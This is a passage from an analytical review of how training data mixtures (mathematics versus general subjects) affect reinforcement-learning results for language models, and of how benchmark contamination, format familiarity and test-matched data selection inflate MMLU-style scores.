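| MMLU training file | General, multiple choice | 99,842 | 34.78% |
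| CrossThink-QA | General, multiple choice | 192,930 | 45.65% |
| Natural Reasoning | General, open-ended | 100,000 | 44.82% |
| NuminaMath | Mathematics | 87,350 | 53.06% |
| CrossThink-Math | Mathematics | 100,000 | 41.51% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 8,523 | 45.04% |

The base model averaged 44.75%, so only NuminaMath brought a large improvement on its own.

For part of CrossThink-QA, a language model listed subtopics of broad topics such as physics and biology, and other models wrote questions on them at several levels of difficulty. These questions had no answer key, so DeepSeek-R1 answered each one several times and its most common answer became the key. Other questions came from textbooks.

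The researchers then mixed the sources in different proportions and trained a model on each mixture for 650 steps, with 128 questions per step. The seven tests include AGIEval, which uses questions from human exams such as law school admission tests. MATH-500 has 500 problems selected from MATH, and AMC23 has 40 problems from a US high school competition.

| Test | Base model | General only | Mathematics only | Two parts general, one part mathematics |
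|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.20% | 72.77% | 74.24% | 74.94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.00% | 52.06% | 54.26% | 57.82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 31.82% | 37.06% | 38.58% | 38.58% |
| AGIEval | 48.59% | 56.56% | 61.39% | 63.71% |
| SuperGPQA | 25.36% | 27.44% | 27.69% | 29.16% |
| MATH-500 | 48.30% | 72.20% | 78.60% | 77.60% |
| AMC23 | 40.00% | 55.00% | 70.00% | 65.00% |
| Average of all seven | 44.75% | 53.30% | 57.82% | 58.12% |
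| Average of the first five | 44.99% | 49.18% | 51.23% | 52.84% |

The 2:1 blend gained 13.4 points on average, and the two mathematics tests account for 58% of that gain. Scores rose by 12.8 points on MMLU-Pro but only 0.7 on MMLU, which fits the earlier finding that written steps help much more on MMLU-Pro. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from how the researchers tested the base model, since Ma and colleagues measured the same model at 60.2% on MATH-500, 12 points higher than the researchers did.

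The paper's abstract lists larger gains on some tests, such as 30.1 points on MATH-500 and 11.3 on GPQA-Diamond. These come from other blends, and no single model achieved all the listed gains.

### A lead of 0.30 points or 1.61

The 2:1 blend beat mathematics alone by 0.30 points on average across all seven tests. The paper's introduction reports a larger gain of 1.61 points in average reasoning accuracy. That is exactly the difference on the five tests outside mathematics, so the researchers almost certainly left out MATH-500 and AMC23. Both figures are correct, but the 1.61-point gain doesn't reflect the mathematics tests, where mixing lowered the average score by 3 points.

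The overall lead is also very sensitive to AMC23, where the 5-point difference comes from two problems. Without that test, the 2:1 blend would lead by 1.18 points.

Another result in the paper is a reason for caution even about the 1.61 points. One blend sampled every source in proportion to its size. General sources supply two-thirds of the examples, so this blend is almost identical to the 2:1 blend, and no source's share differs by more than 0.4 percentage points. Yet it averaged 55.66% on the seven tests and 50.52% on the five general ones. Both averages are more than 2 points below those of the 2:1 blend and also below those for mathematics alone. Unless the two runs differed in a way that Akter and colleagues don't report, chance differences between training runs can be larger than the benefit they attribute to mixing.

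The benefit is more credible because another model showed nearly the same pattern. The researchers trained Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters and a different architecture, for 200 steps. The 2:1 blend again did better than mathematics alone on the general tests, by 1.88 points, and worse on the mathematics tests, by 3.9. Across all seven tests, it led by 0.23 points.

Mixing helped most in subjects that mathematics data don't cover. In the law part of MMLU-Pro, the Qwen model trained on the 2:1 blend gave about 21% more correct answers than the one trained on mathematics alone, and in business about 13% more. Its correct answers on the general tests were also shorter, averaging 385 tokens (pieces of text) compared with 639 for the mathematics-only model.

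### Open-ended questions and harder questions

Akter and colleagues also tested whether removing the answer options, which allow lucky guesses, would help. They took the blend that sampled sources in proportion to their size and made all its questions open-ended. The average score rose from 55.66% to 56.87%. However, scores fell slightly on three of the seven tests, and two more correct answers on AMC23 account for more than half of the average gain. Open-ended questions may well be better for training, but this experiment is weak evidence of that.

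The answer format also affected scores. When the model trained on general subjects had to give only an option's letter, instead of both the letter and the text, its average rose from 53.30% to 54.50%. With the longer format, it had missed rewards when it chose the right option but worded it slightly differently. With letters alone, it averaged 50.95% on the five general tests, almost as much as the 51.23% for mathematics alone. The answer format accounted for most of the lead that mathematics had over general questions in preparing the model for general tests, a lead the paper calls counterintuitive.

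Removing easy questions brought a larger gain. Akter and colleagues discarded the questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly and trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B on the rest. Its average rose from 65.84% to 67.99%, with improvements on all seven tests. Half of the average gain came from solving three more problems on AMC23, while MMLU rose by only 0.03 points. The filter might help because a strong model often gets an easy question right on every attempt and, under the advantage formula, then learns nothing from it.

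The researchers assume that easy questions mostly test knowledge and that hard ones need deeper reasoning. But a small model can also fail a question because it asks for an obscure fact or has a wrong answer key. Training on harder questions can also lower scores in other subjects. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with and without a difficulty filter. The harder set raised scores on competition mathematics by about 6 points but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming, by 9.2.

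### What the MMLU training file contains

The worst result in the CrossThink experiments came from training on the MMLU training file alone. Scores fell from 48.3% to 22.0% on MATH-500, from 40% to 5% on AMC23, and from 74.2% to 69.8% on MMLU itself. This result does not show that training on MMLU's 57 subjects damages a model's reasoning, because the file's name is misleading.

But Hendrycks and colleagues say in their notes on the data that this "auxiliary" training file comes from older multiple-choice datasets, including MCTest, RACE, ARC and OBQA, so its questions weren't written for the 57 subjects. They provided it for models that can't learn from a few examples in the prompt. The MCTest questions are about short children's stories, the RACE questions are about passages from English exams for Chinese school students, and the ARC and OBQA questions are about elementary science.

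RACE dominates the collection. In ncoop57's *mmmlu*, a copy on Hugging Face, the RACE file takes up 154 of about 159 megabytes, or 97%, while a file of law questions takes up less than 1%. RACE's share of the questions is lower than its share of the megabytes, because its questions come with long passages.

The number of examples confirms that Akter and colleagues used the auxiliary file. They list 99,842, the same number as TensorFlow's catalog page for the dataset, *hendrycks_test*. That page lists all of them under abstract algebra, beside the subject's 100 test questions, so it is easy to mistake the file for training data on that subject alone.

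The run shows that reinforcement learning on a collection made up largely of reading comprehension can badly damage a model's mathematics. It therefore provides almost no evidence about balanced coverage. The model may have learned to answer quickly, without working through a problem. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because training on CrossThink-QA, which is also multiple choice, raised MATH-500 to 54.2%. Training on any of the six sources alone lowered the MMLU score, so the fall here isn't unusual. CrossThink-Math lowered it most, to 54.0%.

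The file supplied a quarter of the general-only blend and a sixth of the 2:1 blend. The 53.30% for "general subjects" therefore partly reflects training on school reading exercises. A blend with real questions from law, history and medicine in their place might have done better.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Scores on the general tests improved even when Akter and colleagues trained only on mathematics, which suggests that some of what the model learned carries over. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a more recent model in the same family, on about 47,000 mathematics problems, one by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions and the other by reinforcement learning.

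| Tests | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper gives 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.)

Reinforcement learning and supervised training improved the model's mathematics by a similar amount, but supervised training made it much worse at tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency in more than 20 published models. They attribute this to reinforcement learning changing a model less. When the model wrote a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of likely words at 14 points, and supervised training at 158. Many of the changes from supervised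 training introduced words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which belong in a mathematical solution and not in an email.

The transfer was very uneven, however. Two-thirds of the improvement in other reasoning came from ACPBench, a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. On HeadQA, a set of exam questions for health professionals, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 37.6% to 40.2%. Learning to solve equations can't supply missing medical facts, though it can teach a model to work in careful steps.

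Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index, which divides the average relative gain on a group of tests by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies the result by 100. A low starting score can greatly inflate this number. Two versions with supervised training averaged 45.3% and 45.2% on other reasoning, but their indices were 69 and 742 because the second had improved much less in mathematics. The index is useful for showing whether transfer was positive or negative, but not how large it was.

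Mathematics datasets also differ in how they affect performance across subjects. In the CrossThink experiments, training on NuminaMath alone raised the MMLU-Pro score from 45.0% to 52.1%, while training on CrossThink-Math alone lowered it to 28.1%. Both raised the MATH-500 score above 76%, so a gain in mathematics doesn't guarantee a gain elsewhere.

### Guru and the subjects that need their own data

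Cheng and colleagues tested transfer in more directions. They built Guru, a collection of about 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They took 3,000 problems from each of the six domains and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on each set separately and on all 18,000 together.

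The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another domain. They improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on problems from the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had been pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice brought out abilities they already had, and that the other three domains were less familiar, so the models had to learn new skills.

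Training on the equal mixture matched or beat training on a single domain. This is encouraging for balanced datasets, but the mixture had six times as many problems and included all 3,000 from the target domain. The experiment therefore shows that adding problems from other domains does little harm, but it didn't test replacing some of the target domain's problems with them.

The full Guru collection is much less even. Mathematics has 59% of the problems and science only 4%, so the effective number of domains is 2.5 out of six. The 7B model trained on it averaged 43.3% on 17 tests, about 8 points more than the best competing model. More than a quarter of that lead came from one type of logic puzzle, on which the Guru model scored 39.4% and the competitors 1% or less. On SuperGPQA, which covers a broad range of subjects, the 32B Guru model scored 43.6% after training on several types of reasoning.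 Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the same base model but mainly on mathematics, scored 46.1%.

Guru has no humanities or law, so it covers far less of MMLU's subject list than its six domains might suggest.

### General-Reasoner and the gain from adding subjects

General-Reasoner covers a range of subjects closer to MMLU's. Ma and colleagues started with WebInstruct, the collection of web questions weighted heavily toward mathematics, and kept about 230,000 questions with short, checkable answers. They removed mathematics below university level to make the mixture more balanced. They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the full dataset and, separately, on its mathematics questions alone. Their results and those from CrossThink give four comparisons between training on a mixture and training on mathematics alone.

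| Study and model | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA-Diamond | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akter and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | +3.6 | +1.5 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| Akter and colleagues, Nemotron-H 8B | +1.1 | +1.5 | +5.1 | −3.9 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | +2.0 | +4.4 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | +1.8 | +3.9 | +4.5 | +5.3 |

(Each figure is the mixture's score minus the score for mathematics alone, in percentage points.)

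Any one of these differences could be partly chance, but the mixture did better on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA every time. This is the best evidence that adding general subjects to mathematics improves results on broad tests. The benefit is modest, usually 1 to 4 points. The larger gains on SuperGPQA in General-Reasoner may be partly due to the scoring, because Ma and colleagues gave each of SuperGPQA's 13 disciplines equal weight, which makes science and engineering count for less.

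Comparisons between papers are less reliable. When *RLPR* (2025) re-tested General-Reasoner, it measured 55.4% on MMLU-Pro, whereas Ma and colleagues had reported 58.9% for their 7B model. That difference is larger than the gain from mixing subjects.

The results by discipline also show where the training helped. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B is a useful comparison because it has also learned to follow a prompt and answer in the expected form.

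| MMLU-Pro discipline | Base model | Alibaba's instruction-tuned model | General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Chemistry | 45.1% | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| Engineering | 34.5% | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| Psychology | 54.8% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Law | 25.5% | 31.3% | 32.1% |
| Philosophy | 34.9% | 44.9% | 44.3% |
| History | 39.1% | 48.3% | 47.0% |

General-Reasoner improved on the base model in every discipline, but it clearly beat the instruction-tuned model only in disciplines where questions often involve calculation. The two were about equal in law, philosophy and history, even though General-Reasoner's training data covered the humanities and social sciences. Rewarding correct answers seems to improve a model's reasoning more than its knowledge.

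### From the humanities back to mathematics

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes transfer in the opposite direction, from non-STEM subjects to STEM. NVIDIA first trained a specialist "teacher" for general reasoning on 40 billion tokens of supervised data, mostly worked solutions in science, mathematics and programming. The teacher was then already strong in those fields, so NVIDIA focused the next stage, reinforcement learning, on subjects outside STEM, such as the humanities and sociology. NVIDIA reports "significant improvements on all domains", including those it had not targeted.

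If this holds up, practice at reasoning in the humanities also helps with mathematics, which would be a striking result. But NVIDIA publishes no scores for the reinforcement learning stage alone. Its table compares the model before any of this training with the teacher after both the supervised and reinforcement learning stages. The MMLU-Pro score rose from 85.7% to 87.7%, and the score on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems rose from 84.5% to 92.5%, but most of those gains could come from the supervised stage, which included a large share of mathematics.

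The CrossThink results make some transfer in this direction plausible, since training on general subjects alone raised the MATH-500 score by 24 points. But the general-subject data wasn't limited to the humanities. A quarter of it was Natural Reasoning, which includes STEM questions, and training on Natural Reasoning alone raised the MATH-500 score to 68.6%.

These studies all show that reinforcement learning in one field can improve results in another, but their starting models differ, which affects the explanation. Akter, Ma, Cheng, Huan and their colleagues all started with base models, nearly all from the Qwen family. A base model has had little practice in following a prompt and writing out a solution, so some of what it learns in any subject will help in every other. Qwen models may also be unusually easy to improve. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models got better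 at mathematics even with random or deliberately wrong rewards, while the effect was much weaker in other families.

Nemotron 3 Ultra had gone through extensive supervised training and reinforcement learning before NVIDIA made the teacher, so this kind of basic practice can't explain further gains in mathematics. Separate scores for its non-STEM stage would therefore be better evidence of transfer between subjects than another large improvement in a small base model.

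## Training data that resembles the test

A model that scores higher on MMLU after training on questions from MMLU's subjects may have become better at those subjects, or only better at MMLU. The second possibility is the main objection to the third premise, that training with broad coverage improves ability and not only scores. Training data can resemble a test in at least four ways, and the usual precaution of removing copies of the test questions addresses only one.

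| Resemblance | Example in the training data | Does removing duplicates catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | MMLU's question about chromosomes in a human somatic cell, copied from a website | Usually |
| Reworded question | "How many chromosomes does a skin cell have?" | Rarely |
| Same format | A four-option question about a children's story | No |
| Same subjects in similar proportions | A biology lesson, in a dataset with the same share of biology as MMLU | No |

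### Copies and reworded questions

Test questions easily get into text that developers collect from the web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, traces the copies to several sources: some benchmarks took their questions from the internet, some online quizzes copy questions from benchmarks, and papers and blogs quote individual questions as examples. MMLU is especially exposed because students gathered its questions from free websites.

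Developers usually look for copies of test questions by matching short runs of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, compared their training data with 208 benchmarks, using runs of eight tokens for the questions. The team removed matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. At most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data were contaminated, but the team acknowledges that its method can't find paraphrased or translated questions. Most developers publish no figures on such overlap, according to *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025).

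Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these filters miss. They searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items equivalent to a test question but worded differently. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they used from the programming competition site CodeForces. They then tried the filters described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with several standard methods. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalent items, and all of them together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

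The definition of "equivalent" is broad, however, because an item counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list. This is a common programming exercise, and a student who had practiced it wouldn't be cheating. Applied to MMLU, the same definition would count any biology text from which a model could learn that human cells have 46 chromosomes. A test of knowledge has no clear line between a reworded question and the knowledge that the test is supposed to measure.

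Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on new versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in the form of stories. Accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as after training on exact copies. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related test, stayed at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gain reaches new questions from the same test but not a related test. TrueDetective is a weak control, though. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown. Training on reworded MBPP problems did help with a related test, raising the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

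A more realistic experiment used four reworded versions of each question per 10,000 training examples. Three small models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than the same models trained without these rewordings. But the rate of four per 10,000 comes from MBPP, and the researchers found no reworded MuSR questions in the parts of Olmo 3's data they searched. The experiment shows that contamination at this rate would raise scores, but it doesn't show that the rate is typical.

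A fuller check is possible for a small dataset. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. Doing the same for the 10 million pairs in GLAN would take far more work. Li and colleagues removed GLAN pairs that contained benchmark questions, which removes copies but probably misses reworded questions.

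### What MMLU-CF's lower scores measure

Zhao and colleagues built MMLU-CF to keep models from scoring well by memorizing test questions. They had found that some models, given only a question from MMLU, reproduced its answer options exactly. They collected new questions, sampled them by difficulty, had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude rate each one, and kept those that averaged more than 4 out of 5. They then reworded the questions, shuffled the options and, with 50% probability, replaced one option with "None of the other choices".

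GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU but 73.4% on MMLU-CF. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 85.3% to 71.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 71.4% to 58.2%. Memorized questions do not explain all of these drops. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the new questions before making each change.

| Questions | GPT-4o | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | |
| New questions, as collected | 79.8% | −8.2 |
| With rewording | 78.6% | −1.2 |
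| With shuffled options as well | 77.9% | −0.7 |
| With some options replaced as well | 73.4% | −4.5 |

Rewording and shuffling should make little difference to a model that understands the question, and together they lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.9 points. Zhao and colleagues report a larger drop when they made the same changes to MMLU itself, which suggests some memorization. Replacing an option with "none of the others" lowered the score more, but that is ambiguous evidence because models tend to avoid this answer even when it is correct.

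The largest drop, 8.2 points, came from switching to different questions. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder ones, and the mix of subjects also changed. Computer science makes up only about 3% of MMLU but is the largest field in MMLU-CF, where GPT-4o scored just 55.5% on it. If the 14 fields in MMLU-CF had the same shares as in MMLU, with MMLU's subjects grouped as in *MMLU-Pro*, GPT-4o would score about 76% on MMLU-CF. The mix of subjects therefore explains nearly 3 points of the total drop, more than rewording and shuffling combined.

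MMLU-CF also keeps half of its questions secret, which helps detect future contamination. Before the public half was released, scores on the two halves differed by less than one point in 96% of comparisons. A later model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on those questions. But this comparison can't detect training on the same format or subjects, because that would raise both scores.

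### Practice with the format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025; first version July 2024) examined what happens when some models have had more training on a type of task than others, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing pretraining text by its effect on benchmark scores.

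Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers estimated the difference at equal compute with the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the compute used for pretraining, c is the point on the log scale at which scores start to rise above chance, α is how fast they then rise, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

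The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested the models again. For MMLU, they used its auxiliary training file of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups shrank to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

This result is persuasive because the training file is mostly reading comprehension, which could have taught the older models how to answer a four-option question but not much law or medicine. The GSM8K result, where the difference also shrank to 0.5 points, is harder to interpret. The shared training for that test consisted of about 600,000 mathematics examples, which could have improved the models' mathematics as well as their familiarity with the task.

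Changing the format produced further evidence. In a cloze evaluation, the prompt doesn't list the options together, and the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability of following the question. The table gives the difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after shared training |
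|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Newer models had no clear advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the cloze form, which researchers normally used for these benchmarks at the time. They did have an advantage when the same questions were put in MMLU's format. Memorized questions are an unlikely explanation, because they should have helped in the cloze form too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models did better on MMLU largely because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they knew more.

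A gain of several points on MMLU after instruction tuning can therefore come from training on the format alone, particularly if the base model had little training on multiple-choice questions. The comparison doesn't show that models had stopped improving, because it holds compute constant and so leaves out any progress from training with more of it. It also covers only open models up to 2024.

Two later studies extended the method. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, not including MMLU. This training raised the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones). Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before training and 88% after it.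 Unequal preparation may therefore explain some of the differences between rankings that other researchers have attributed to separate abilities. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing a model without extra training still shows how well it performs as released.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replaced the fine-tuning data with reinforcement learning on the test questions. A model first trains on one question with a known answer. It then trains on the rest without an answer key, receiving a reward when its answer matches the most common one among its attempts. In published mathematics results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had trained for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the extra training, most of that lead disappeared, although a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions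 kept an advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their procedure is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it may have taught the base model some of the skills the other versions had already learned. Either way, their result adds to the doubts about large gains from reinforcement learning on Qwen base models.

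### Choosing text to match a test

A developer who borrows MMLU's subject list creates the fourth kind of resemblance on purpose. Using the subject names doesn't guarantee a higher score, as GenQA's 2.4 million questions on MMLU's topics showed. Studies of pretraining give clearer evidence, because researchers can change which web pages they train a model on while keeping the amount of text the same.

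In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of MMLU and HellaSwag. The MMLU mixture contained much more science and technology, followed by history and health. The HellaSwag mixture had more text on home and hobbies and on fashion and beauty.

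A 1-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture chosen for both MMLU and HellaSwag scored 32.7% on MMLU and 60.1% on HellaSwag, compared with 30.3% and 57.5% for one trained on the original web text. The average of seven tests not used to choose the mixture rose more, from 53.8% to 57.0%. However, about three-quarters of that gain came from three tests of school science, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, which cover material close to MMLU's science subjects. Accuracy hardly changed on two commonsense tests, WinoGrande and Social IQa.

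*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, matched text to tests more closely. Its method, BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking), uses a model that represents texts as points, with similar texts close together. For each benchmark example, BETR ranks a sample of 10 million web documents by their closeness to that example. A document's score is its best rank across all the examples. A fast classifier then learns to predict which documents score highly and rates the rest of the web text. The top 10% becomes the training data.

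The researchers did this for ten common tests, including MMLU, and separately for 39 others. They trained each 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| How the text was chosen | MMLU | Average of the ten common tests | Average of the 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quality filter | 63.1% | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| Similarity to the ten common tests | 62.6% | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Similarity to the 39 other tests | 63.1% | 65.0% | 46.4% |

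Making the training data resemble the ten common tests raised the average score on those tests by 1.7 points and lowered the average on the other tests by 2.1 points. Leaked test questions don't explain the gain. In smaller training runs, the ten-test average was 62.3% when the researchers removed copies of test questions from the training data and 62.5% when they left them in.

One of the smaller runs also used text matched to MMLU alone. It scored 53.0% on MMLU, compared with 48.9% when the text matched all ten tests. But its average over the ten tests was 56.9%, compared with 62.3% from matching all ten and 56.0% from unfiltered text. Its HellaSwag score was 9 points lower than with all ten as targets. Matching MMLU was therefore a poor way to select text that improves a model in general, even though the test's 57 subjects cover a wide range of knowledge.

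As the researchers matched text to more of the 39 other tests, the average score on the ten common tests stayed flat for the first five matched tests and then improved steadily. This supports matching text to a variety of tasks, which is different from covering a variety of subjects in one type of question.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a smaller model. Choosing text to match three new tests improved accuracy on those tests but reduced it on the seven original ones. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) reports that data aligned with benchmarks can raise narrow scores but limit broader development, while more varied data improve generalization. Researchers are still refining this kind of selection. *OPUS* (2026) guides the selection of pretraining text by its similarity to benchmark questions, and *LinMix* (2026) looks for better mixtures of the topics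 and formats that Wettig and colleagues defined.

### When matching the test is legitimate

A developer can reasonably reply that training should prepare a model for its tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that benchmarks reflect people's judgments about which tasks are useful, so text that suits many benchmarks should be widely valuable. It adds that developers already choose data this way indirectly, by keeping whatever raises benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which better prepared runners and which the organizers let everyone do.

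This reply is convincing when the test is a fair sample of what users need. If many users ask about drug interactions and a test includes a representative set of such questions, more pharmacology in the training data will help those users and raise the score. People ask chatbots about medicine, law and history, so the reply justifies training on many of MMLU's subjects. It doesn't justify copying MMLU's proportions or its four-option format, since neither reflects what users ask.

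Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a stronger version, in which developers add every common task to the training data and stop relying on models to generalize far beyond it. They accept that this may be enough for practical usefulness, but say that developers should then disclose that the training and test data are not separate. A high score would still be informative about familiar tasks, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can reason about unfamiliar ones, which the argument for broad coverage needs.

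### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A higher score after training on MMLU's subjects has at least three possible explanations besides leaked questions: familiarity with the format, more knowledge of the subjects, or better reasoning. These explanations predict different results on questions that vary in subject and format.

| Test questions | If it learned the format | If it learned the subjects | If it reasons better |
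|---|---|---|---|
| Same subjects, same format | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Held-out subjects, same format | Higher | Little change | Higher |
| Same subjects, open-ended | Little change | Higher | Higher |
| Held-out subjects, open-ended | Little change | Little change | Higher |

Holding out subjects is not enough to show that a model reasons better. Training on a file of mostly reading comprehension raised older models' MMLU scores, so a gain in virology after training on other subjects could still come from practice with multiple choice. Only the last row separates better reasoning from both other explanations, and only if the questions require reasoning.

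A model may know a fact and still fail to produce it when the question format changes. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became available to a model during training. When a fact had already appeared in another format, the model could use it by the expected point in 72.3% of cases for multiple-choice questions, but in only 49.7% for open questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds that rewording affects answers in both directions, so a lower score on reworded questions may partly reflect sensitivity to wording rather than memorization.

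Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing a model trained on many subjects with one trained on a few, using otherwise matched data. The test should consist of open-ended problems from subjects missing from both training sets, and the models should score well above chance on it. If the broadly trained model consistently scored higher, that would be good evidence that coverage had improved its reasoning.
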